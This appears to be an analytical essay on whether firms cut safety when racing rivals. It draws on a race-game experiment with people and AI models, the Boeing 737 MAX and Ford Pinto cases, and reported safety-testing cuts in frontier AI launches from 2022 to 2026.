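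People were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so (coefficient 0.61, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe chose it about 65% of the time after a rival did. This is plausible, since people often copy their opponent's last move in other repeated games. But some pairs were more reckless than others throughout, so a rival's last move also reflects how reckless the pair was in general. When these differences were accounted for, the coefficient fell to 0.28 (p = 0.06).

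The evidence on position is less clear. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players were less likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were (coefficient −0.30 per step, p = 0.048). Without a control for what the player did in the first round, the coefficient is −0.24 and no longer statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.11).

The direction of the effect also depends on the player's own last move. The table converts the coefficients into the chance that a player chooses Unsafe, assuming that chance would be 50% if the players were level.

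| Moves in the previous round | One step behind | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% | 43% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 46% | 54% |
| Both unsafe | 45% | 55% |

Among players who had just played Safe, those who were behind were more likely to play Unsafe next, which fits the paper's title, but this effect nearly vanishes if the rival had played Unsafe. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the leaders were more likely to do so again. When the analysis assumes that the gap has the same effect whatever the last moves were, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play (0.11, p = 0.06).

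Winners also played Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points on average. The rules make this almost inevitable, because luck plays no part in how far a player moves and whoever has chosen Unsafe more often is ahead. The laggard is therefore always the player with the safer record so far, although the title suggests a laggard that turns reckless.

This makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put a player ahead. People who tend to play Unsafe take the lead and then keep playing it, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind, so the title may still be right. To test it properly, experimenters would have to assign the lead at random, as Aghion and colleagues assigned positions in their experiments on innovation effort. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates are not causal.

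The analysis also can't show whether level rivals cut safety most, because it fits a single slope to the gap between rivals. That slope can capture a steady rise or fall in unsafe play from laggard to leader, but not a peak in the middle.

### AI models in the same game

In August 2026, a team that again included Han reported on AI models playing the game. In each race, copies of the same model ran both companies. The main comparison covered seven models, most of them small and cheap rather than their developers' strongest. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

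The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe at each level of risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

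The Gemini models responded to risk more than people did, and the two OpenAI models hardly responded. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so its average of 33% doesn't describe its behavior at either level. Each model's figures in the table come from only ten races per risk level.

People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. The researchers sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's games fit three of these patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fit two.

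The AI models differed in what their choices depended on. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move and measured how heavily it relied on each piece of information. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight and the gap for 14%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 51% and 4%. For GPT-5-nano, they were 4% and 44%, but GPT-5-nano played Unsafe so rarely that the predictions were not much use.

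In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last, 30% in the middle and 20% in front. This is consistent with the idea that laggards take more risks, but the researchers counted players tied for first as leaders, so the figures don't separate secure leaders from level rivals. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe between 84% and 87% of the time in every position.

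When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as run by someone who welcomed risk, the order reversed. The model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when it was in front and 50% when it was last, probably because unsafe moves had put it in front. Across seven models, changing this description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk had made no visible difference to how they played.

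It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this only on a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected earnings only 17%. Its choices also depended on the story in the prompt. It never chose Unsafe when the story was a technology race, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories with identical rules.

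*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an earlier tournament in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, whereas OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. The Gemini models were aggressive in the AI race too, but the two OpenAI models differed by 37 percentage points, so a model's maker doesn't reliably predict how it will play.

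### From a £2 prize to an AI company

A prize of £2 is tiny compared with what AI companies compete for. Most studies have found that larger stakes make little difference to how people play such games, but there are exceptions. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016), people in Japan played for several different amounts and cooperated less when more was at stake. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* found that game-show contestants were more likely to try to take the whole prize when it was relatively large. In an AI race, though, higher stakes would also make a setback more costly, so it is hard to say whether they would make developers more or less likely to cut safety.

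The form of the risk matters more for who cuts safety. Losers never suffered a setback, so the experiment covers only the case in which an accident harms the winning developer but not the losers. That is the case in which, by the simple calculation used earlier, laggards are most tempted to cut safety. At the highest risk level, losing could be better than winning. Suppose a player opened with Safe against a rival who always played Unsafe, and then switched to Unsafe. After nine rounds, the player would be half a step behind and keep 16.6 units, while the winner could expect only 11.8. A real developer that had skipped its tests could still face lawsuits or a dangerous leak after losing the race.

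Unsafe moves in the experiment couldn't hurt anyone else, so participants had no moral reason to avoid them. People might be more careful if their choices endangered strangers. But a developer also loses less from an accident that mostly harms outsiders, which gives it less reason to be careful. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

The gaps were also small. A player could gain at most half a step on a rival in each round, and most races were short, so few participants can have fallen hopelessly behind. The results are therefore weak evidence of when a laggard gives up, and weightlifters provide better evidence. They took the most risk when they were a few places behind the leader, and less when they were further down.

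Finally, each player decided alone and within two minutes. In a company, safety staff can object to a launch, managers can overrule them, and investors can press for speed. Role-playing exercises come somewhat closer to this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes one called Intelligence Rising, in which participants act as the leaders of AI companies and states. Its facilitators report that players, mostly from the United States and Europe, are more comfortable portraying Western leaders than Chinese ones. The facilitators do not know whether the more confident portrayals are more accurate.

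## Catching up in other industries: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Ford Pinto

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and Ford's Pinto car are two of the best-known product disasters in American business, and people often blame both on a company that fell behind and cut safety to catch up. For these cases to support the idea that laggards cut safety most, each company must have been behind and must have done less safety work because of its rivals.

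### Boeing's position in 2011

In December 2010, the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing short-haul airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing's competing aircraft was the 737, a design from the 1960s. In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that the company should probably build an entirely new aircraft, which might arrive towards the end of the decade.

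American Airlines changed Boeing's mind about designing a new aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The airline had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, but in spring 2011 it told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, which one analyst estimated would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. In July, American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and committed to 200 from Boeing, half of them the re-engined model that became the 737 MAX.

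Boeing launched the MAX about nine months after Airbus launched the A320neo, and airlines began flying it about 16 months after they began flying the A320neo. The two companies were close in the market as a whole, though. In 2011, Boeing delivered 372 737s and Airbus delivered 421 aircraft of the A320 family. By March 2017, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX. Boeing was therefore behind with one product but nearly level as a company, so the case is at least as good a fit for the theory that level rivals cut safety as for the theory that laggards do.

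Boeing didn't make the bold bet that a laggard makes in models of risky research, either. An all-new aircraft would have been bolder, since it would have taken longer and cost more but might have beaten the A320neo. Boeing instead put new engines on its existing design, a more predictable choice that Airbus had already made. The danger came from what Boeing did to keep the MAX similar to the older 737, not from re-engining itself.

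### How the MAX became dangerous

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. In some conditions, this made the aircraft's nose more likely to rise, which could lead to a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly when nothing else was wrong.

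Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it quickly. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, is based on pilots responding within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". In 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing about the change. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

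One of Boeing's main goals for the MAX was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to it after a short computer course, without simulator training. Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose up to about $390 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have taken roughly 7% to 8% of that profit.

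The table lists some of Boeing's decisions and the reasons the committee found for them.

| Decision | Year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 2,000 working hours from repeat tests of the aircraft's electronics | 2012 | To lower costs |
| Rejected a computer-based check on the airspeed readings | 2013 | Cost, and the risk that the FAA would require simulator training |
| Described MCAS as an addition to an existing system | 2013 | To avoid a "greater certification and training impact" |
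| Postponed the repair of a faulty warning light until 2020 | 2017 | To combine it with the launch of a later model |

The warning light was supposed to alert pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. It was inoperative on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, and Boeing kept this from airlines and the FAA until after the first crash.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor set off MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control.

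Boeing's design was one of several causes. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was off by 21 degrees, and that the mechanics who installed it had not detected the error. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the motor that was forcing the nose down. The captain did not record that step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. The investigators also concluded that the missing warning had made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening.

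### Whether Airbus was the reason

Boeing reversed its plans within months of American's call, which is strong evidence that Airbus drove it to re-engine the 737. The evidence that Airbus caused the later safety cuts is weaker. The committee describes "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, but cites a *New York Times* article for this. None of the reasons in the table mentions Airbus, and all of them concern cost, certification and training, which would matter to a manufacturer however many rivals it had.

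Competition from Airbus still plausibly contributed to the training goal. An airline flying 737s would have to retrain its pilots if it switched to Airbus, so an easy move to the MAX gave it a reason to stay with Boeing. A monopolist would have had less need to make the move easy, because its customers could not have gone elsewhere. The hurry is also well documented. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave the chief project engineer stock options after the first flight as thanks for his work.

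Boeing made similar mistakes with the 787 Dreamliner, when it was ahead of Airbus. The 787 entered service in 2011, more than three years before Airbus's competing A350. In January 2013, regulators grounded it after two battery incidents. American accident investigators later found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that FAA oversight had been inadequate, much as the House committee found with the MAX. The comparison is imperfect, because the 787 was years late and Boeing was losing money on each one it built, so it was in a hurry then too.

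Management culture may explain both cases better than Boeing's competitive position does. Current and former employees told the committee that after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, schedules and costs gradually took priority over engineering. Boeing was not short of money, since between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, about six times the estimated $7 billion it saved by not designing a new aircraft.

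Weak regulation also made the cuts easier. The FAA let selected Boeing employees check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. An internal FAA review drafted between the two crashes found that Boeing had complied with the rules. A company can therefore do less safety work than it should without breaking any rule. A stricter regulator might have stopped Boeing whether it was ahead of its competitor or behind.

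The MAX is also hard to describe as a deliberate gamble. The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. Laggards in the theoretical models knowingly accept risk because they have little to lose, whereas Boeing had a great deal to lose and seems to have misjudged the risk. According to the committee, Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Boeing also kept assuming that pilots would react in time, despite a contrary result in its own test.

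The courts have not settled how much Boeing's managers knew about the danger. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one employee, a former chief technical pilot, who was acquitted the following year. The Justice Department later decided that Boeing had breached the settlement, and a judge rejected the plea deal that followed. In November 2025, the judge dismissed the case at the government's request, although he disagreed with dropping it (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, in Spanish).

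Civil cases against Boeing have continued. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reports that another bereaved family was preparing to ask a federal jury for damages. Investors have also sued Boeing for allegedly concealing the MAX's safety problems, but an appeals court ruled that a lower court had wrongly let them sue as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

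### Ford and the imported small car

By the late 1960s, imported cars, led by the Volkswagen Beetle, made up about a tenth of American car sales. Ford was the second-largest American carmaker but built no car that small in the United States. It designed the Pinto to weigh less than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote in 1980 that critics accused Ford of "undue haste" in trying to bring such a car to market.

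Mark Dowie made the best-known version of this accusation in *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 article in the magazine *Mother Jones*. According to Dowie, carmakers usually took about 43 months to develop a car, but Ford allowed about 25 for the Pinto. To save time, Ford began making the factory tools before it had finished the design. By the time crash tests revealed a problem, changing the car had become more expensive.

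Ford was well behind Volkswagen in small cars but level with General Motors, whose Chevrolet Vega went on sale in September 1970, one day before the Pinto. Either rivalry could have made Ford hurry, so the Pinto is a poor test of whether it is more dangerous to be behind a rival or level with one.

The Pinto's fuel tank was behind the rear axle, with little space to absorb a collision. A rear-end crash could push the tank against bolts on the axle housing and puncture it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court described changes costing $15.30 per car that would have protected the tank in rear-end collisions at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The court also described a 1971 Ford report that recommended delaying better tank protection across several models from 1974 to 1976 to save $20.9 million.

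That report is good evidence that Ford put off safety work to save money, but much weaker evidence that it did so because of the Beetle. Ford wrote the report after the Pinto had gone on sale, and the report covered other models too. The weight and price limits connect the design to the imports, but Ford's engineers had some choice about how to meet them.

### A memo about a different danger

Dowie's article made another Ford document famous. It compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the deaths, injuries and damage that this would avoid:

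| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Vehicles modified | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The benefits came to about $49.5 million, well below the cost. Many readers took this as proof that Ford had decided to let Pinto owners die in fires because compensating their families would be cheaper than fixing the car.

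Ford's staff wrote the memo in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale, to argue against a proposed federal safety rule. It covered fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were cars and light trucks from the whole American industry. The $200,000 was based on the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) figure for the cost of a death to society, and was not an estimate of what Ford would have to pay in court.

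The memo is weak evidence of pressure to catch up. It shows Ford resisting a safety rule because of its cost, but the rule would have applied to every carmaker, so it would not have put Ford at much of a disadvantage against its American rivals.

### The recall and the trials

The *Grimshaw* case arose from a 1972 crash in which another car hit a Pinto that had stalled on a California motorway. The driver died and her 13-year-old passenger suffered severe burns. In February 1978, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. That June, shortly before a planned NHTSA hearing, Ford agreed to recall about 1.5 million cars and fit a shield between the tank and the bolts.

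Three teenagers died in August 1978 when a van hit their Pinto in Indiana, and the state prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide. According to Epstein, Ford had the trial moved about fifty miles, to the small town of Winamac, because it feared local prejudice. The jury acquitted the company in March 1980.

### How dangerous the Pinto was

Dowie estimated that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people and perhaps as many as 900. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz challenged this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). NHTSA had counted 27 deaths in rear-end collisions that damaged a Pinto's fuel system. That count was probably incomplete, but Schwartz thought the true number was much closer to 27 than to several hundred.

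Schwartz also compared the Pinto with other cars. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos made up 1.9% of cars on American roads and were involved in 1.9% of fatal accidents with a fire, which suggests that the Pinto's risk of a fatal fire was average. The table shows deaths per million cars of each model from all accidents, not only those with fires.

| Model | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| AMC Gremlin | 274 | 315 |
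| Chevrolet Vega | 288 | 310 |
| Datsun 510 | 294 | 340 |
| Ford Pinto | 298 | 322 |
| Toyota Corolla | 333 | 293 |
| Volkswagen Beetle | 378 | 370 |
| Datsun 1200/210 | 392 | 418 |

The Beetle, the leader that the Pinto was trying to catch, had a higher death rate in both years, so on this measure the laggard's car was no more dangerous. The comparison is rough because it doesn't account for who drove each model, how far they drove or how old the cars were. Schwartz also accepted that the Pinto had a somewhat worse record than similar cars for fires after rear-end collisions, the problem that made it notorious. Most likely, Ford built an ordinary small car with one unusually bad weakness that it could have fixed cheaply.

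Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, question whether anyone at Ford chose to trade lives for speed. They conclude from original documents and interviews with people involved that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. They argue that the Pinto resulted from separate parts of the company routinely doing their own jobs, under the industry's usual practices and the regulations of the time. Federal rules on fuel leaks in rear-end collisions did not take effect until the 1977 model year, and many American cars had the fuel tank behind the axle.

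The account of Dennis Gioia, who coordinated recalls at Ford in the 1970s, fits this. He later wrote that he had voted against recalling the Pinto because he had seen only a few reports of fires and no clear pattern. But in *Grimshaw*, a former Ford executive testified that senior managers had approved production knowing that the tank was vulnerable and that cheap fixes existed. The two accounts are partly compatible, because some managers may have known about the weakness without anyone treating it as a choice between safety and the launch date.

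Theories of races treat a developer as one decision-maker that weighs the chance of winning against the chance of an accident. If nobody at Ford weighed these chances, its position in the market could still have affected safety through deadlines and cost limits that each department took as given. In that case, a company might cut safety much more than its managers would choose if they saw all the consequences together.

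### The trouble with famous disasters

Both cases are well known because people died, so they are a biased sample of companies that were trying to catch up. Suppose 100 laggards and 100 companies level with their rivals each launch a product, 20 in each group cut safety, and one in 20 of those cuts leads to a famous disaster. Each group would then have one disaster on average. Someone who studied only the laggard's disaster would find a company that was behind and had cut safety, even though laggards in this example are no more likely to cut safety than level companies.

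The evidence is biased too. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records about the MAX, and found evidence of countdown clocks, rejected safety features and complaints about schedules. Nobody has searched Airbus's records for the A320neo as thoroughly, because it has had no comparable disaster. Some of what looks damning at Boeing might also be common at manufacturers whose products were safe.

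Hindsight can also affect whether a company seems to have been behind, level or ahead. Boeing was behind with a new model, nearly level in sales and ahead with the 787. Ford was behind Volkswagen and level with General Motors. Either story can therefore seem to support someone who already believes that laggards are reckless or someone who blames close competition.

Famous stories are also hard to correct. Nearly 20 years after Schwartz's article, a columnist for the trade publication WardsAuto repeated the story of the exploding Pinto, and a Ford manager wrote in to object. The manager had an obvious interest in defending Ford, but based the correction on Schwartz's research.

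A fairer test would include every product launched in an industry, record each company's competitive position before the launch, and compare safety work whether or not an accident followed. The death rates for small cars come closest to this. They don't show laggards doing worse, but they measure results, not how much safety work each company did. For frontier AI models, launch dates and system cards make part of this comparison possible without waiting for a disaster.

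## Frontier AI launches from 2022 to 2026, and who was ahead

In the record of AI launches, safety cuts should cluster where the developer had a close rival if level rivals cut most, or where the developer was behind if laggards cut most.

### A rule for coding the launches

To guard against hindsight, the table below sets each developer's position using rankings and reports from before the launch, and only then records what the developer shortened, skipped or added. A developer counts as level if its best released model was within about three months of the best rival's, as a leader if it was further ahead, and as a laggard if it was further behind. Few rankings covered chatbots before 2023, so the earliest positions depend on reports of which companies had working chatbots.

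The rule doesn't count the model a developer is about to launch. In early July 2025, xAI's best released model was nearly five months old and rivals had overtaken it, but Grok 4 then scored at or near the top of several rankings. xAI's managers presumably expected this, so they may have behaved like level rivals. The table gives a second possible position where the first is doubtful.

Evidence is strong if the developer confirmed what happened or its own documents show it. It is medium if it comes from insiders, outside researchers or a developer's unchecked account of its own work, and weak if it shows that the developer hurried but not that it dropped a particular safety step. A late or missing system card counts as a cut in disclosure, even if the developer ran the safety tests.

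| Launch | Position beforehand | What happened to safety work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, Anthropic (held back in 2022) | Level, perhaps laggard | Added: Anthropic delayed the release | Medium |
| ChatGPT, OpenAI (November 2022) | Level, perhaps leader | Unclear: OpenAI launched in about two weeks | Weak |
| Bing chatbot, Microsoft (February 2023) | Laggard, perhaps leader | Unclear: Microsoft relied partly on testing with the public | Weak |
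| GPT-4, OpenAI (March 2023) | Leader, perhaps level | Added: OpenAI tested it for about six months | Medium |
| Bard, Google (March 2023) | Laggard, perhaps level | Cut: a manager reportedly overruled safety reviewers | Medium |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI (May 2024) | Level | Cut: OpenAI squeezed key tests into a week and published the system card late | Strong |
| R1, DeepSeek (January 2025) | Laggard | Cut: no system card | Strong |
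| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google (March 2025) | Level, perhaps laggard | Cut: the model card came three weeks late | Strong |
| o3, OpenAI (April 2025) | Level, perhaps laggard | Cut: testers reportedly had days instead of months | Medium |
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (May 2025) | Level | Mixed: Anthropic added safeguards but narrowed a security rule | Strong |
| Grok 4, xAI (July 2025) | Laggard, perhaps level | Cut: the model card came six weeks late | Strong |
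| GPT-5.2, OpenAI (December 2025) | Level, perhaps laggard | No documented cut: the system card came out on launch day | Strong on the card, weak on the tests |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot (October 2026) | Laggard | Added: Moonshot removed cyberattack material from training | Medium |

### One company holds back and hurries at once

*How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a *New York Times* column (Roose, 2023), reports that an executive told OpenAI's staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot fast. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. According to the software developer Simon Willison's summary of the column, OpenAI released it mainly so that other companies would not upstage it. OpenAI was preempting rivals it thought were close. Google had shown a chatbot in 2021, and Anthropic had built one but not released it.

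Many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) quotes. This is good evidence that the launch was quiet, but not that OpenAI skipped a test, because a company might not tell all its safety staff about a product it considers a minor addition to what customers can already use.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was still testing GPT-4, a much stronger model that had six months of testing before its launch in March 2023. OpenAI was in the same position in the race both times, so its position can't explain why it hurried ChatGPT and held back GPT-4. But GPT-4 was more capable, so OpenAI could expect a mistake with it to do more harm.

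GPT-4 is the only launch in the table by a leader. By March 2023, ChatGPT had tens of millions of users and Google had not yet opened Bard to the public. But OpenAI began testing GPT-4 before it had this lead, so the long testing period is weak evidence of what a company does once it feels secure.

Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, wrote with colleagues in 2023 that Anthropic had also held Claude back until another company released a similar product, to avoid adding to the hype about AI. The delay fits the idea that a developer level with its rivals can show restraint while they do. Once a rival had released its product, waiting could no longer prevent the rush that Anthropic had wanted to avoid.

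### What OpenAI did with a year in front

In July 2023, early in GPT-4's year at the top of Epoch AI's index, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to prevent far more advanced AI from causing an existential catastrophe. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power for this work, but unnamed sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) said the company never delivered it.

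OpenAI's broken promise to its safety team is the best evidence in the record of a clear leader neglecting safety. The table leaves it out because it was not a launch. A broken promise also differs from a cut in existing work, since OpenAI might have given the team more computing power than its rivals gave theirs and still fallen far short of the promised 20%. But competition for first place is very unlikely to have forced the shortfall in the months when no rival's released model matched GPT-4.

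### GPT-4o and the one-week test

By May 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI no longer had a clear lead. In July, *The Washington Post* (republished by the Sun Journal) reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said safety staff were pressured to meet the May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party.

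A representative of the team responsible confirmed that the tests took one week. The representative said this was long enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it". An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

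The team had also prepared for the short schedule by rehearsing for weeks, lining up human evaluators in several cities and warning OpenAI's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This fallback let the company keep its date without releasing a model that had failed, but it did not protect against a danger that only a longer test would have found.

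OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* makes the episode look less extreme, because it shows that the one-week test was only part of the safety work. More than 100 outside testers examined versions of the model from early March until late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and finishing about six weeks after it. The one-week test was still the part meant to catch the worst risks. OpenAI published the card in August, almost three months after the launch.

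Nobody in the *Post*'s account says a rival was the reason for the launch date. OpenAI announced GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. That timing would fit an attempt to preempt Google, but it is only circumstantial evidence.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine o3, its next reasoning model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises the report, says people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources. In some specialised tests, experts retrain a model to see whether it could help make biological weapons, and OpenAI had run some of these only on older, weaker models. It also tested intermediate versions of models that it then kept developing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*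 quotes one tester calling the shorter schedule "reckless".

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated safety framework.

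Press accounts of the same report differ on OpenAI's position. The Decoder said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM said it was racing to stay ahead of them, and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* said it was trying to keep a healthy lead. A healthy lead is the least plausible of the three, because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before OpenAI's o3.

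OpenAI's reported testing time thus fell from six months when it was ahead to a week, and then to days, when it had close rivals. This fits the idea that level rivals cut safety most, and comparing a company with itself removes some differences in culture and management. But the figures exaggerate the fall, because the six months for GPT-4 seem to cover all its testing. It is fairer to compare them with the ten weeks of outside testing that GPT-4o had before launch.

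Other things also changed over those two years. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often and with less new training. If each model differs less from the last, a shorter test may be enough, and automated tests can replace some of the human work. But OpenAI might release models less often if it had no close rivals, so part of this explanation could itself be an effect of competition.

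### Companies that were catching up

Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February 2023. The company was far behind Google in search but had access to the best-known chatbot technology. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios that month that nobody can build "the perfect product in a lab" and that the company had to test it with people, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* recounts. A monopolist might also argue for testing in public, so his remarks are not evidence that Microsoft dropped tests because of Google.

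Google had declared its own "code red" after ChatGPT appeared and hurried to release Bard. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that Google's AI governance lead had overruled reviewers on her team who thought Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added further risks to their review and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch. If Bloomberg's account is right, this is the clearest case of a laggard setting aside safety advice to catch up.

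It is less clear how far behind Google was. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted in 2025 that OpenAI had released a chatbot first, but said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its own (Fortune, 2025). His account favours his own company, but Google did have the research and staff to build a competitor, so it may have been behind in products but level in technology.

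DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 in January 2025 with a technical paper but no system card. Its previous model had roughly matched GPT-4o about seven months late, which makes DeepSeek a laggard by any reasonable classification. DeepSeek had not published system cards for its earlier models either. Because the omission didn't vary with DeepSeek's competitive position, it is weak evidence of what that position caused.

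Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and its model card, which served as a system card, on 16 April. It told TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July without a card and published one on 20 August. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered critics by saying that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though it had not yet published the results. Neither card was as late as GPT-4o's, but both companies' replies were about testing and don't excuse the late disclosure.

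A laggard can also give up performance for safety. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Kimi was well behind the leading closed models at the time. If Moonshot's account is accurate, it is a counterexample to the claim that laggards always neglect safety.

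### Pressure without a documented cut

By late 2025, the lead had changed hands so often that Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* compared the race to musical chairs. Google released Gemini 3 that November, and about two weeks later Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Fortune reported that he told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising.

In his memo, Altman also said that a new model would launch the following week and had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and published a system card the same day. A model so close to launch must already have finished most of its training, so the memo can't have hurried it much.

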